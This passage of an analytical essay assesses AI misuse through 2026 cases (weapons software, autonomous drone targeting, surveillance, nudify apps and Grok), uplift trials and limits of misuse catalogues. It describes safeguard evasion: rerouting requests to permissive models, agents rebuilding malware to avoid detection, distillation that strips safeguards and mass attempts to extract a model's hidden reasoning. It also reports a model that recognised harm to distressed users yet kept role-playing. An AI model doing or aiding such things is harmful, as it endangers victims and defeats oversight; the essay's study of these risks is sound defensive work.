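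A more capable model probably wouldn't write a much more effective flirtatious message or fraudulent letter. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic partly credits the stronger safeguards on those models for the absence of hacking cases. But the builders also accomplished a lot with less capable models.

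Some applications were little more than a set of instructions. An operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. It refused several requests, including some for covert interrogation. The operator had other means of collecting messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and offered to pay for information. Anthropic describes attempts to recruit informants but does not report that anyone agreed. It believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

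Other builders produced a lot of text that almost nobody read. In Kenya, one person had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, phrased to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens, and used the same template to advertise retail brands. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own platform. Anthropic assessed that the posts stayed within a network of fake accounts and local influencers and did not reach the wider public. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic examined drew little visible response. Finding an audience is one part of propaganda that a model hardly makes easier. The operations in the 2026 report that reached the most real people did so through state media, including radio and television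 stations that already had audiences.

### Software for weapons

Weapons also need explosives, motors and a test site, which no model can supply. Anthropic describes four groups that used Claude for weapons software, and says they were working with hardware they already understood and could obtain. Two of the four were apparently professionals in China's defence industry.

The least conventional team was a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile and another family of missiles. The cell used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software, which steers and steadies a vehicle in flight. Its members managed several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

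The cell then fired a guided rocket in a field test, and within hours its members were asking Claude to work out why the test had failed. Anthropic could see little of the rest of the programme, so it is unclear whether the software or the hardware was at fault. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service. The ballistic missile's range of more than 2,000 kilometres was a stated goal. However, before Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built a simulation program that runs without Claude, which the cell can keep using.

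A small Russian team, probably freelancers, set out to build a swarm of drones that would explode on hitting their targets. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. The team used Claude to write the software for coordinating the drones, steering them to a target and deciding when to detonate. The team designed the drones to select and attack targets, including people, without a human decision.

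To recognise those targets, the team trained a classifier on footage of combat in Ukraine, sorted into enemy and friendly. This was an older, narrow kind of model, like the bird classifier the nature reserve could have trained. A general-purpose model made the surrounding software much easier to write, but the team still needed the classifier. The team tested in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report a flight. The team claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other state bodies, which Anthropic could not verify.

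The 2026 report also includes five biological cases involving working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, so we can't call these cases misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition.

### Faces and locations

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, posted a video of glasses that could identify strangers. When the wearer looked at someone, the system found the person's name and, in some cases, their phone number and home address. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* points out that large technology companies had declined to release such a product because of the danger. The companies had foreseen the misuse, but their restraint did not stop two students from building a version from parts anyone could buy.

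*Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024) reports that the coding took four days. The students were experienced amateur builders, whose earlier projects included a robotic tentacle and a flamethrower. The glasses, which have a built-in camera, cost a few hundred dollars. Existing services searched for faces and looked up addresses. In *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024), the students explain that a language model connected these parts by reading the web pages that turned up and inferring who the person was, so the whole process ran automatically. A patient person could have done much of this by hand, but that takes time, which matters when the stranger is about to board a train.

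One of those strangers was Kashif Hoda. A young man approached him at Harvard Square station, said he recognised him and mentioned his work, but the train doors closed before Hoda could ask how the man knew. WBUR (2025) reports that Hoda found out a month later from the video. Because he had no part in the project, his account helps confirm that the glasses worked on at least one person who wasn't expecting them. Neither his account nor a promotional video shows how often they failed.

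The students did not release their code, and they published instructions on how people can remove themselves from the search services. Ardayfio argued that the people who now knew about such a tool and could protect themselves outnumbered those who might misuse it by several orders of magnitude. But one stalker can do more harm than many warned people can prevent, and Henkel and Kremer report that privacy experts doubt whether anyone can remove themselves completely from such services. Still, the parts were on sale before the students made their video, and the students told Henkel and Kremer that almost nobody they had spoken to knew this kind of face search existed.

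Other builders have used models to locate people. In the cases Anthropic describes, they worked mainly from text rather than photographs. The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria also used Claude to locate Uyghur businesses and particular individuals there. An account that Anthropic ties to S2T, a commercial surveillance company, gave Claude social-media posts in batches of about 25. Claude returned each author's likely location, social group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Anthropic banned the account at the pilot stage. Anthropic's account of what S2T was building closely matches a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which had obtained a leaked brochure for an S2T product.

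### Sexualised images of real people

"Nudify" applications turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. More is publicly known about their sales and victims than about who builds them. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimates that the trade is worth up to $36 million a year. Some of the apps have appeared in ordinary app stores. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 such apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026).

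The customers need no technical skill. In September 2026, federal prosecutors accused a 23-year-old man of using an app to alter hundreds of photographs, some of them of children, according to Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026). If the charge is true, somebody else had already paid the fixed cost of building the app, and he needed only the pictures. The same month, New York prosecutors seized 12 websites with fake sexual images of celebrities. The images depicted 1,200 people, according to Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026).

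In December 2025 a major developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, released a tool that could do something similar. It let all users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, generate and edit images. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes how users of the social network X, which Grok was part of, could alter pictures of real people by typing a short request. They didn't have to build anything, find an obscure website or pay a specialist supplier, and X provided both the photographs and the audience.

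The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and found that 65 per cent were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group used an AI tool to classify the pictures and did not look at users' requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The total therefore includes images generated from a text description, and we can't tell how many showed a real person who had not consented. If one in ten did, that would be 300,000 images.

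On 9 January 2026 xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in images. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies in November under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website after X announced its changes, and that limiting the feature to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

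These are allegations, and Rankin notes that both states draw heavily on news reports, so the lawsuits add less independent evidence than their number suggests. Virginia also argues that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent sexualised images of this kind. If so, the industry already knew about this misuse, and at most its scale was a surprise. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that, four months before the states sued, xAI had itself sued a man who had used Grok to make such images of adults and children.

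## How large is the effect, and who gains most?

To measure the difference AI makes, researchers have to compare people who have it with similar people who don't, because we can't tell from these cases what the builders would have managed without a model.

### Compared with what?

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other means available. Suppose a journalist gives a model to ten people who have never programmed, and seven of them build a fake shop that would fool a customer. If six of another ten beginners manage it with a search engine and an ordinary website builder, the model's uplift is one extra success per ten people. If the journalist tested only the first group, all seven successes would appear to be due to the model.

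The fair way to measure a model's effect is to compare it with the best alternative the person could really have used. For the swindler who writes to beekeepers, that might be a freelance programmer or a phishing kit from a criminal forum, while an intelligence service has its own staff. The alternative also changes over time. Once people can download a good open-weight model, a new closed model may add little, even though AI as a whole has helped them a great deal. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one could find a small increase every time and never notice how large the total has become.

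Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools allow, depends on more than uplift. Suppose n people attempt a certain misuse, each has a probability p of succeeding, and each success does harm H on average. The expected harm is npH. If a model changes n from n₀ to n₁ and p from p₀ to p₁, and H stays the same, then

marginal risk = H(n₁p₁ − n₀p₀).

If 100 people attempt a harmful project and 5 per cent succeed, there are 5 successes. A model that raises the success rate to 7 per cent brings the total to 7. If the model also makes the work look so easy that 200 people try, the total is 14. A controlled trial can estimate the change in the success rate but not the change in the number of people who try, because the researchers decide how many take part. Since making the work easier makes many more projects worth attempting, a trial may miss much of the marginal risk.

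### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help with dual-use laboratory work, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone on the same five tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

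Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On one task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Without the internet group for comparison, this result would have suggested that two-thirds of beginners learned a laboratory skill because of the model.

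So few people finished the main sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results from all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them, but a much larger effect is unlikely. The AI group also got further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

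The participants' experience may explain why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how a skilled person does the work. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong details, which a beginner may not recognise. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

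Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved since 2025, and people have probably become more skilled at using them. However, the trial supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which someone working in secret would have to find.

Beginners seem to gain much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5 per cent of the questions correctly without AI and over 17 per cent with it. The groups were small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written questions, and 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did the computing tasks.

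### Trials with security tasks

Hacking is computer work too, and the measured gains from AI are large. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 participants, mainly by experience, and gave an AI programming agent to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network. Experts scored each weakness the participants found from 1 to 8 points by severity.

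People with AI averaged 66 points, and people without it averaged 27. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI and three of the 20 without it found a weakness in the network's internal section, which outsiders could not reach directly.

The highest individual score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. Among the people who reached the internal section, those with and without AI covered about the same number of machines. Only three people in one of these groups got that far, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that AI helped more people past a difficult step without helping the strongest participants get further.

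Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once on its own. It scored 76, more than the average for people with AI, but never got into the internal section. People working with the agent could get in, which few managed unaided.

AI also made people less careful about what they attacked. Fifteen of the 20 people who used it attacked or scanned something outside the permitted area, compared with two of the others. Doing so is a serious fault in a professional tester but doesn't matter to a criminal, who has no permitted area. The researchers chose their model partly because it rarely interrupted authorised work with safety objections, and a criminal would probably also choose a model that rarely objects.

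*Beyond Automation* doesn't separate beginners from experts, but *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) does. In this trial, 24 novices and 24 experts tried to work out what two unfamiliar programs did without seeing their source code. Each person had AI help with one of the programs, chosen at random. The researchers measured the rate of understanding by marking the written explanations and dividing each mark by the time taken. With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98 per cent, to a level statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts' small gain was not statistically significant.

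These novices averaged two years' experience, so they knew far more about their subject than the laboratory beginners did about theirs. The trial used models from 2024 and 2025, whose answers sometimes misled people. Because of a model's suggestion, three participants reported a flaw that didn't exist, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the parts of the program where it was supposed to be.

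### The 832 banned accounts

A trial shows what volunteers can do in a set time, but not what malicious people actually ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises what each account did and matches it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

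Of these accounts, 574 (69 per cent) had sought help developing capabilities, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, a later stage of a live attack.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. Suppose each part were scored from 0 to 10, and somebody with clear criminal intent had built working malware but had no known victim. Scores of 9, 9 and 0 would multiply to 0 but add up to 18 out of 30. Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, because it would want to find this person before there was a victim. But as Guru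 and colleagues acknowledge, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Attackers may have started asking for more dangerous help, and Guru and colleagues did find more requests connected with work inside a victim's network. They acknowledge that Anthropic may also have become better at detecting dangerous accounts, which could explain part of the rise. They chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough detail about them, so a change in how thoroughly Anthropic documented its cases could also have affected the share.

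The study compared each person's technical skill, as Anthropic judged it, with the rest of their risk score and found a correlation of r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8 per cent (r²) of the variation in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues conclude that what separates low-risk from high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how well they set up AI agents to carry out a whole attack.

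The correlation does not support a claim that strong. The rest of the score measures how much the model contributed and how much harm might follow, so a beginner who obtains dangerous code can score as high as an expert who breaks into a bank. The selection of accounts could also hide a link between skill and danger. If investigators notice people who are either very skilled or asking for something alarming, the unskilled people they notice will mostly be those with alarming requests, and skill will seem to matter less than it does among attackers in general.

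The study also covers only one provider and uses a scale which that provider designed. Its most important limitation is that it has no comparison group, so although it shows what 832 people wanted from Claude, it can't show what they could have done without it.

### What criminals tell each other

Bengio and colleagues found that cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Criminal forums are one of the few places to look for such data. AI companies see only their own customers, but researchers who read these forums can observe people who use any model or none, and can find out whether AI tools are changing their business.

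In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely and later added a smaller sample running to July 2026.

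Hughes and colleagues found a lot of talk about AI but only modest change. People who could already program used models to save time on ordinary coding, much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets before. People who couldn't program got little from the models, partly because the forums already offered ready-made scripts that worked. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw. The clearest uses were in schemes that depended on automation before language models existed, such as networks of fake social-media accounts, romance scams, and ad-funded websites full of filler text.

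Products advertised as criminal chatbots attracted much excitement and many requests for free access, but few reports of success. The apparent makers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a claim by Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon that AI crime tools are surging on the dark web. The number of tools on offer could well be surging while most buyers get little out of them.

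From January 2026, many forum members began using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing. Few of them got rich from it. Members often announced a finished project and then complained that nobody would pay for it. They also reported falling prices for software services and a shortage of freelance work. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found similar worries on underground forums. If their fears are justified, the buyers of criminal software gain at the expense of those who used to write it.

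Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so they could not see invitation-only groups, government hackers or people who keep their methods to themselves. They argue that real breakthroughs should still have left more traces, because boasting brings status on these forums and AI helps to sell products. This seems reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but it applies less to someone like the Mali consultant, who had no reason to post on a hacking forum.

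### Has AI closed the gap between states and lone actors?

One side of the dispute holds that AI lets small actors run what a CyberScoop headline called "state-level hacking campaigns." Guru and colleagues similarly write that operating across every stage of an attack is no longer limited to the most sophisticated attackers. Supporters of this view can cite several of Anthropic's cases, in which one person did what used to take a group.

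The trials support the weaker claim that AI narrows the gap between people with different levels of skill. In *Beyond Automation*, seven of the 20 people with AI still found nothing in the internal section in eight hours. A state also has resources that no trial tested, such as informants, access to phone networks, and staff who can spend years on one target.

However, the models are improving faster than researchers can publish trials. In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The laboratory trial is over a year old, and the experiment with novices and experts is older. We can't tell from either what a beginner could do with a model released this autumn.

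RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, published by the British defence think tank in August 2026, argues that money drives change in cybercrime more than technology does. Ransomware used techniques that were nearly a decade old when it became a major business in the late 2010s. It grew once criminals began to attack organisations instead of individuals, divided the work among specialists, and took payment in cryptocurrency. These criminals already have more potential victims than they can handle. When the group Cl0p used one software flaw to take data relating to over a thousand victims, it appeared to struggle to manage them all. A model that finds more ways into networks does little to help a gang in that position.

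The argument works well for ransomware gangs, but it depends on the attacker wanting money from many victims. A man stalking a former partner has one victim and doesn't need to launder money. The hacktivist who published a directory of a political movement's supporters didn't need to either. Hughes and colleagues, who are sceptical about AI's effect on hacking, consider its use for harassment a more urgent problem.

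RUSI also argues that criminals innovate when their existing methods stop being profitable. If so, they have been slow to adopt AI partly because the old methods still work, and better defences could push them to adopt it faster. Their modest use of AI today is therefore weak evidence that it will still be modest in five years.

The claim that most misuse repeats old crimes fits the forum evidence. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) likewise describes criminals sharing tools, prompts and access to expand existing kinds of fraud. But an old crime can do more harm when it becomes cheaper. In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC judged that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Both sides could accept that judgement, and much of their disagreement is about whether to call such an increase a transformation.

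### Novices, experts and organisations

The trials and the forums seem to give conflicting evidence about who gains most. Novices gained more than experts in *Decompiling the Synergy*, but on the forums, the people who found AI useful were those with skills.

Part of the answer is that the two kinds of study use different comparisons. In a trial, a novice without AI works unaided or with whatever tools the researchers allow. A novice on a criminal forum can buy or copy a script that someone else has already tested. For common crimes, that script is the best alternative to AI, and a model offers little improvement over it. For an unusual project there is no script, so the novice is in a position closer to that of the trial participant without AI. AI may therefore help novices most with the kinds of misuse that forum researchers are least likely to see.

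Explaining a program for an hour is also a different task from building one that keeps working for months. Forum members said a person needs to know roughly how code works to see which part has broken, and complaints about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain grew more common in 2026. A novice can quickly build a first version with a model's help and then be unable to repair it.

Experts mostly gain time. In a survey run alongside the penetration-testing trial, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI for that work in the past year. Respondents came from security communities and personal contacts, so AI enthusiasts may be over-represented. Of those who used AI, 87 per cent said that a human still had to step in at some point. An expert knows when to step in and can use the hours saved to attack more targets, though neither trial measured this use of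 the time.

None of these trials studied organisations. A gang or a government agency can usually hire the skills it lacks, so a model mainly saves it wages and time. This may be a smaller improvement than a novice's doubled performance, but it applies to a much larger operation. If AI doubles the output of a man who defrauds ten people a year, he has ten more victims. An improvement of only 1 per cent would give a gang that defrauds 10,000 people a year a hundred more, provided it has the staff to deal with them and a way to move the money.

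## Why can no list of misuses be complete?

To decide what to block, a planner needs a list whose entries describe what somebody would actually do. Old categories such as fraud, spying and harassment are too broad for this, though a dozen of them would cover nearly every case. "Fraud" covers both the beekeeper letters and the fake dating apps, and a filter that catches one would probably miss the other. Low fixed costs make the number of specific entries very large. Even if tools stopped getting cheaper, the planner couldn't finish the list, because some misuses are hidden from her or haven't happened yet.

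### Abilities that nobody has tested for

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) pointed out that developers can predict how good a model will be on average but not which particular things it will be able to do. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (another name for weights), but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. A version with 13 billion was right 8 per cent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80 per cent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

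Some of that jump may come from the scoring, since an addition counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model has an independent 20 per cent chance of getting each digit of a three-digit answer right, it gets the whole answer right 0.8 per cent of the time. If the chance per digit rises to 93 per cent, that figure rises to about 80 per cent. Scoring each digit separately might have shown steadier progress. But for misuse the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one, because malware that is nine-tenths correct may not run. Even when progress is gradual, a planner can track it only on tasks she has thought of.

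No tester can try every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ possible strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of the rest. Ganguli and colleagues note that a whole area of a model's competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to type a prompt that calls for it.

Researchers gave language models of different sizes short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asked them to predict who would reoffend, a task the researchers think nobody should give to a language model. The largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, an algorithm built for the purpose. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Neither is a good predictor, and the data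 have known errors and biases. But the model had acquired a questionable ability and a racial bias without anyone trying to give it either.

An application can inherit abilities from its underlying model that its builder never wanted. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. Similarly, the volunteer who built the bird guide has thought about egg collectors, but a visitor might also get the guide to write phishing messages at the nature reserve's expense.

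### Tools added after release

A developer tests a model at one point in time with a particular set of tools, but other people keep adding tools to it afterwards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had built software that let Claude Code carry out many stages of an attack by itself. By September 2026, the company had found every class of attacker it investigated using this approach. Anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of the group's software.

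CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a notice from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports many incidents involving such frameworks. The targets include federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. Testing the underlying model alone would not have measured what the model could do inside one of these frameworks.

Other people can also retrain a model, or train a new one on its answers. Anthropic found that a new model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about either subject. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic accuses several competitors of copying Claude this way, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But if the finding is right, a planner listing a model's misuses would also have to consider models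 that don't exist yet and that she will never see.

### Harm that depends on context

The studio that ran the fake dating apps gave Claude instructions that read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. Anthropic says the deception and the charges were "not visible from inside any exchange". The same flirtatious messages would be harmless entertainment for a user who knew a machine was writing them. They were harmful mainly because of the studio's advertising, which never reached the model. A rule against such messages would also shut down honest companion services.

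In a small number of the sampled conversations, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning but kept playing its character. Those cases are failures of a safeguard, and better training might prevent them. Better training could do little about the other conversations, because the harm in them was hidden.

People can also take part in a harmful project without knowing what it is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

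In two of Anthropic's biological cases, scientists used Claude for research on new toxins that could lead either to medicines or to weapons. Anthropic had built its biological filter to keep novices from making known weapons, so it did little to impede this work. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't allow beneficial research and stop harmful research when the two look alike, and that the company also needs to know who the user is.

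### Projects made of ordinary requests

A harmful project can also consist of requests that each look like ordinary office work. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. He asked for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic says seem "individually mundane". The purpose was much clearer in his briefings to his director, which described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

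Anthropic saw a similar pattern in another case, where refusals worked better on openly harmful requests than on harmless-looking parts of the same work.

A list of forbidden requests can't easily stop a harmful project made up of ordinary requests. Suppose office work consists of 100 kinds of request and a project uses five of them. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five. Nearly all of these projects would be innocent, and nobody could check them one by one for the few that aren't. Forbidding the individual requests would also block innocent work, such as writing tender documents.

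A planner could judge the purpose of a whole project instead of listing the combinations, but only if she could see enough of the project. This would work for the Moscow case if all the documents passed through accounts she could connect. But the dating-app studio used models from several developers, each for a different job, so no single developer handled the whole operation.

### Adversaries who change course

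A list of misuses goes out of date because people who find one route closed look for another. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then rerouted biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The Russian-linked espionage group described earlier had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild the malware if they did.

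A planner who blocks the misuses on her list also changes what the list should include, because people can switch to other misuses. If a developer trains its model to refuse to write letters demanding fake registration fees from beekeepers, a swindler can instead sell the beekeepers fake insurance or collect money for a fake bee charity.

An incomplete list is still useful, because every change of plan it forces adds to the swindler's fixed cost. In the earlier example, he made a profit of $28,000 from the beekeepers. If each redesign costs $2,000, fourteen of them would use up that profit. Cost is much less likely to deter a state intelligence service or an obsessed former partner.

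### How far catalogues lag behind

The ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques shows how a good list can fall behind. MITRE (2026), which maintains it, describes the catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations", so a technique gets an entry only after someone has noticed it being used.

In their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 malicious actions and matched every one to an entry in version 18 of ATT&CK. Yet these matches did little to show which attackers were most dangerous. The group behind the campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because its software let Claude choose and carry out one step after another with little human direction. ATT&CK had no entry for this autonomous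 orchestration, although it listed the individual steps.

MITRE has added more about AI since version 18. Version 19 came out in April 2026, before Guru and colleagues published their study. Its additions included "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", according to the security company SCYTHE. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 222 techniques in that version's section on company networks, compared with 227 in version 20, released in October. MITRE says the additions in version 20 include techniques that use AI or target it, and the release also records an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The gap is narrower than it was in version 18, but MITRE still added the new entries after attacks had taken place.

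How much the gap matters depends on what the catalogue is for. According to CISA, the new frameworks change only the speed, scale and variety of attacks, not attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they look for. The old entries are therefore still a good guide for an engineer deciding what to repair first, but an investigator trying to pick out the most dangerous of several hundred accounts needs the missing entry.

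Other lists have gaps because their authors focused on different risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combined published lists of AI risks into a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By March 2026 the database contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 subdomains such as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. Only 7 per cent of the documents mentioned risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

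These figures cover AI risks of every kind, including accidents and pollution, so they don't directly measure how many misuses each list left out. A document can also cover the fraud subdomain without mentioning any fraud that resembles the dating apps. The combined database contains only risks that someone had already thought of.

The growth of the MIT AI Risk Repository is also hard to interpret. Its *Repository Update* (2025) gives totals of about 770 categories in August 2024 and over 1,700 by December 2025. Nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 categories, and nine added that December contributed about 200. The difference between the two batches may mean only that some authors divide risks more finely than others.

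### What a clean test can rule out

Statistics can sometimes put a number on what a list or a test has missed. Suppose that a developer sends a model 3,000 test requests and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

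(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1 per cent.

Finding no harmful answers in testing may prove little about a widely used model. As a rule of thumb, if n tests produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For illustration, after 3,000 clean tests the rate could still be 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 harmful answers a day if people send the model a million requests a day. To show with the same confidence that there is no more than one a day, the developer would need about three million clean tests.

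The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of what people will ask, but testers write only the requests they can think of. If none of the 3,000 involves a certain misuse, the clean result doesn't show how the model would respond to it.

### Counting what has turned up only once

A different estimate starts from the cases that a developer has found. I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, and ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have missed. If N cases include n₁ types that have each turned up exactly once, the chance that the next case belongs to a type not yet seen is roughly

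n₁/N.

If investigators have 1,000 cases of misuse, including 40 types they have seen only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be a new type is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. This works because a case removed at random from the 1,000 and then seen again would look like a new type only if it had been the only example of its type, which is true of 40 cases.

This estimate gives investigators a rough proportion for unlisted misuse instead of a vague worry, and they can watch whether it falls as they collect more cases. They can't use it to predict what the new types will be, and it depends on what they count as a type. If they sort all 1,000 cases into fraud, malware and harassment, they may find no type with only one case, and the estimate drops to zero. If they sort frauds by the group of victims, the frauds against beekeepers and stamp dealers become separate types,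 and the estimate rises. Both ways of sorting are valid, but investigators need the finer one to see that a filter for known letters may miss the next letter.

### Why these estimates fail for misuse

Both calculations assume that future cases will come from the same source as past ones. Adversaries deliberately break this assumption. Anthropic found that an AI company trying to copy Claude's abilities ran a trial of over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the company then used the few successful techniques in a much larger campaign. A success rate estimated from the trial would have been misleadingly low, because the company went on to repeat only what had worked.

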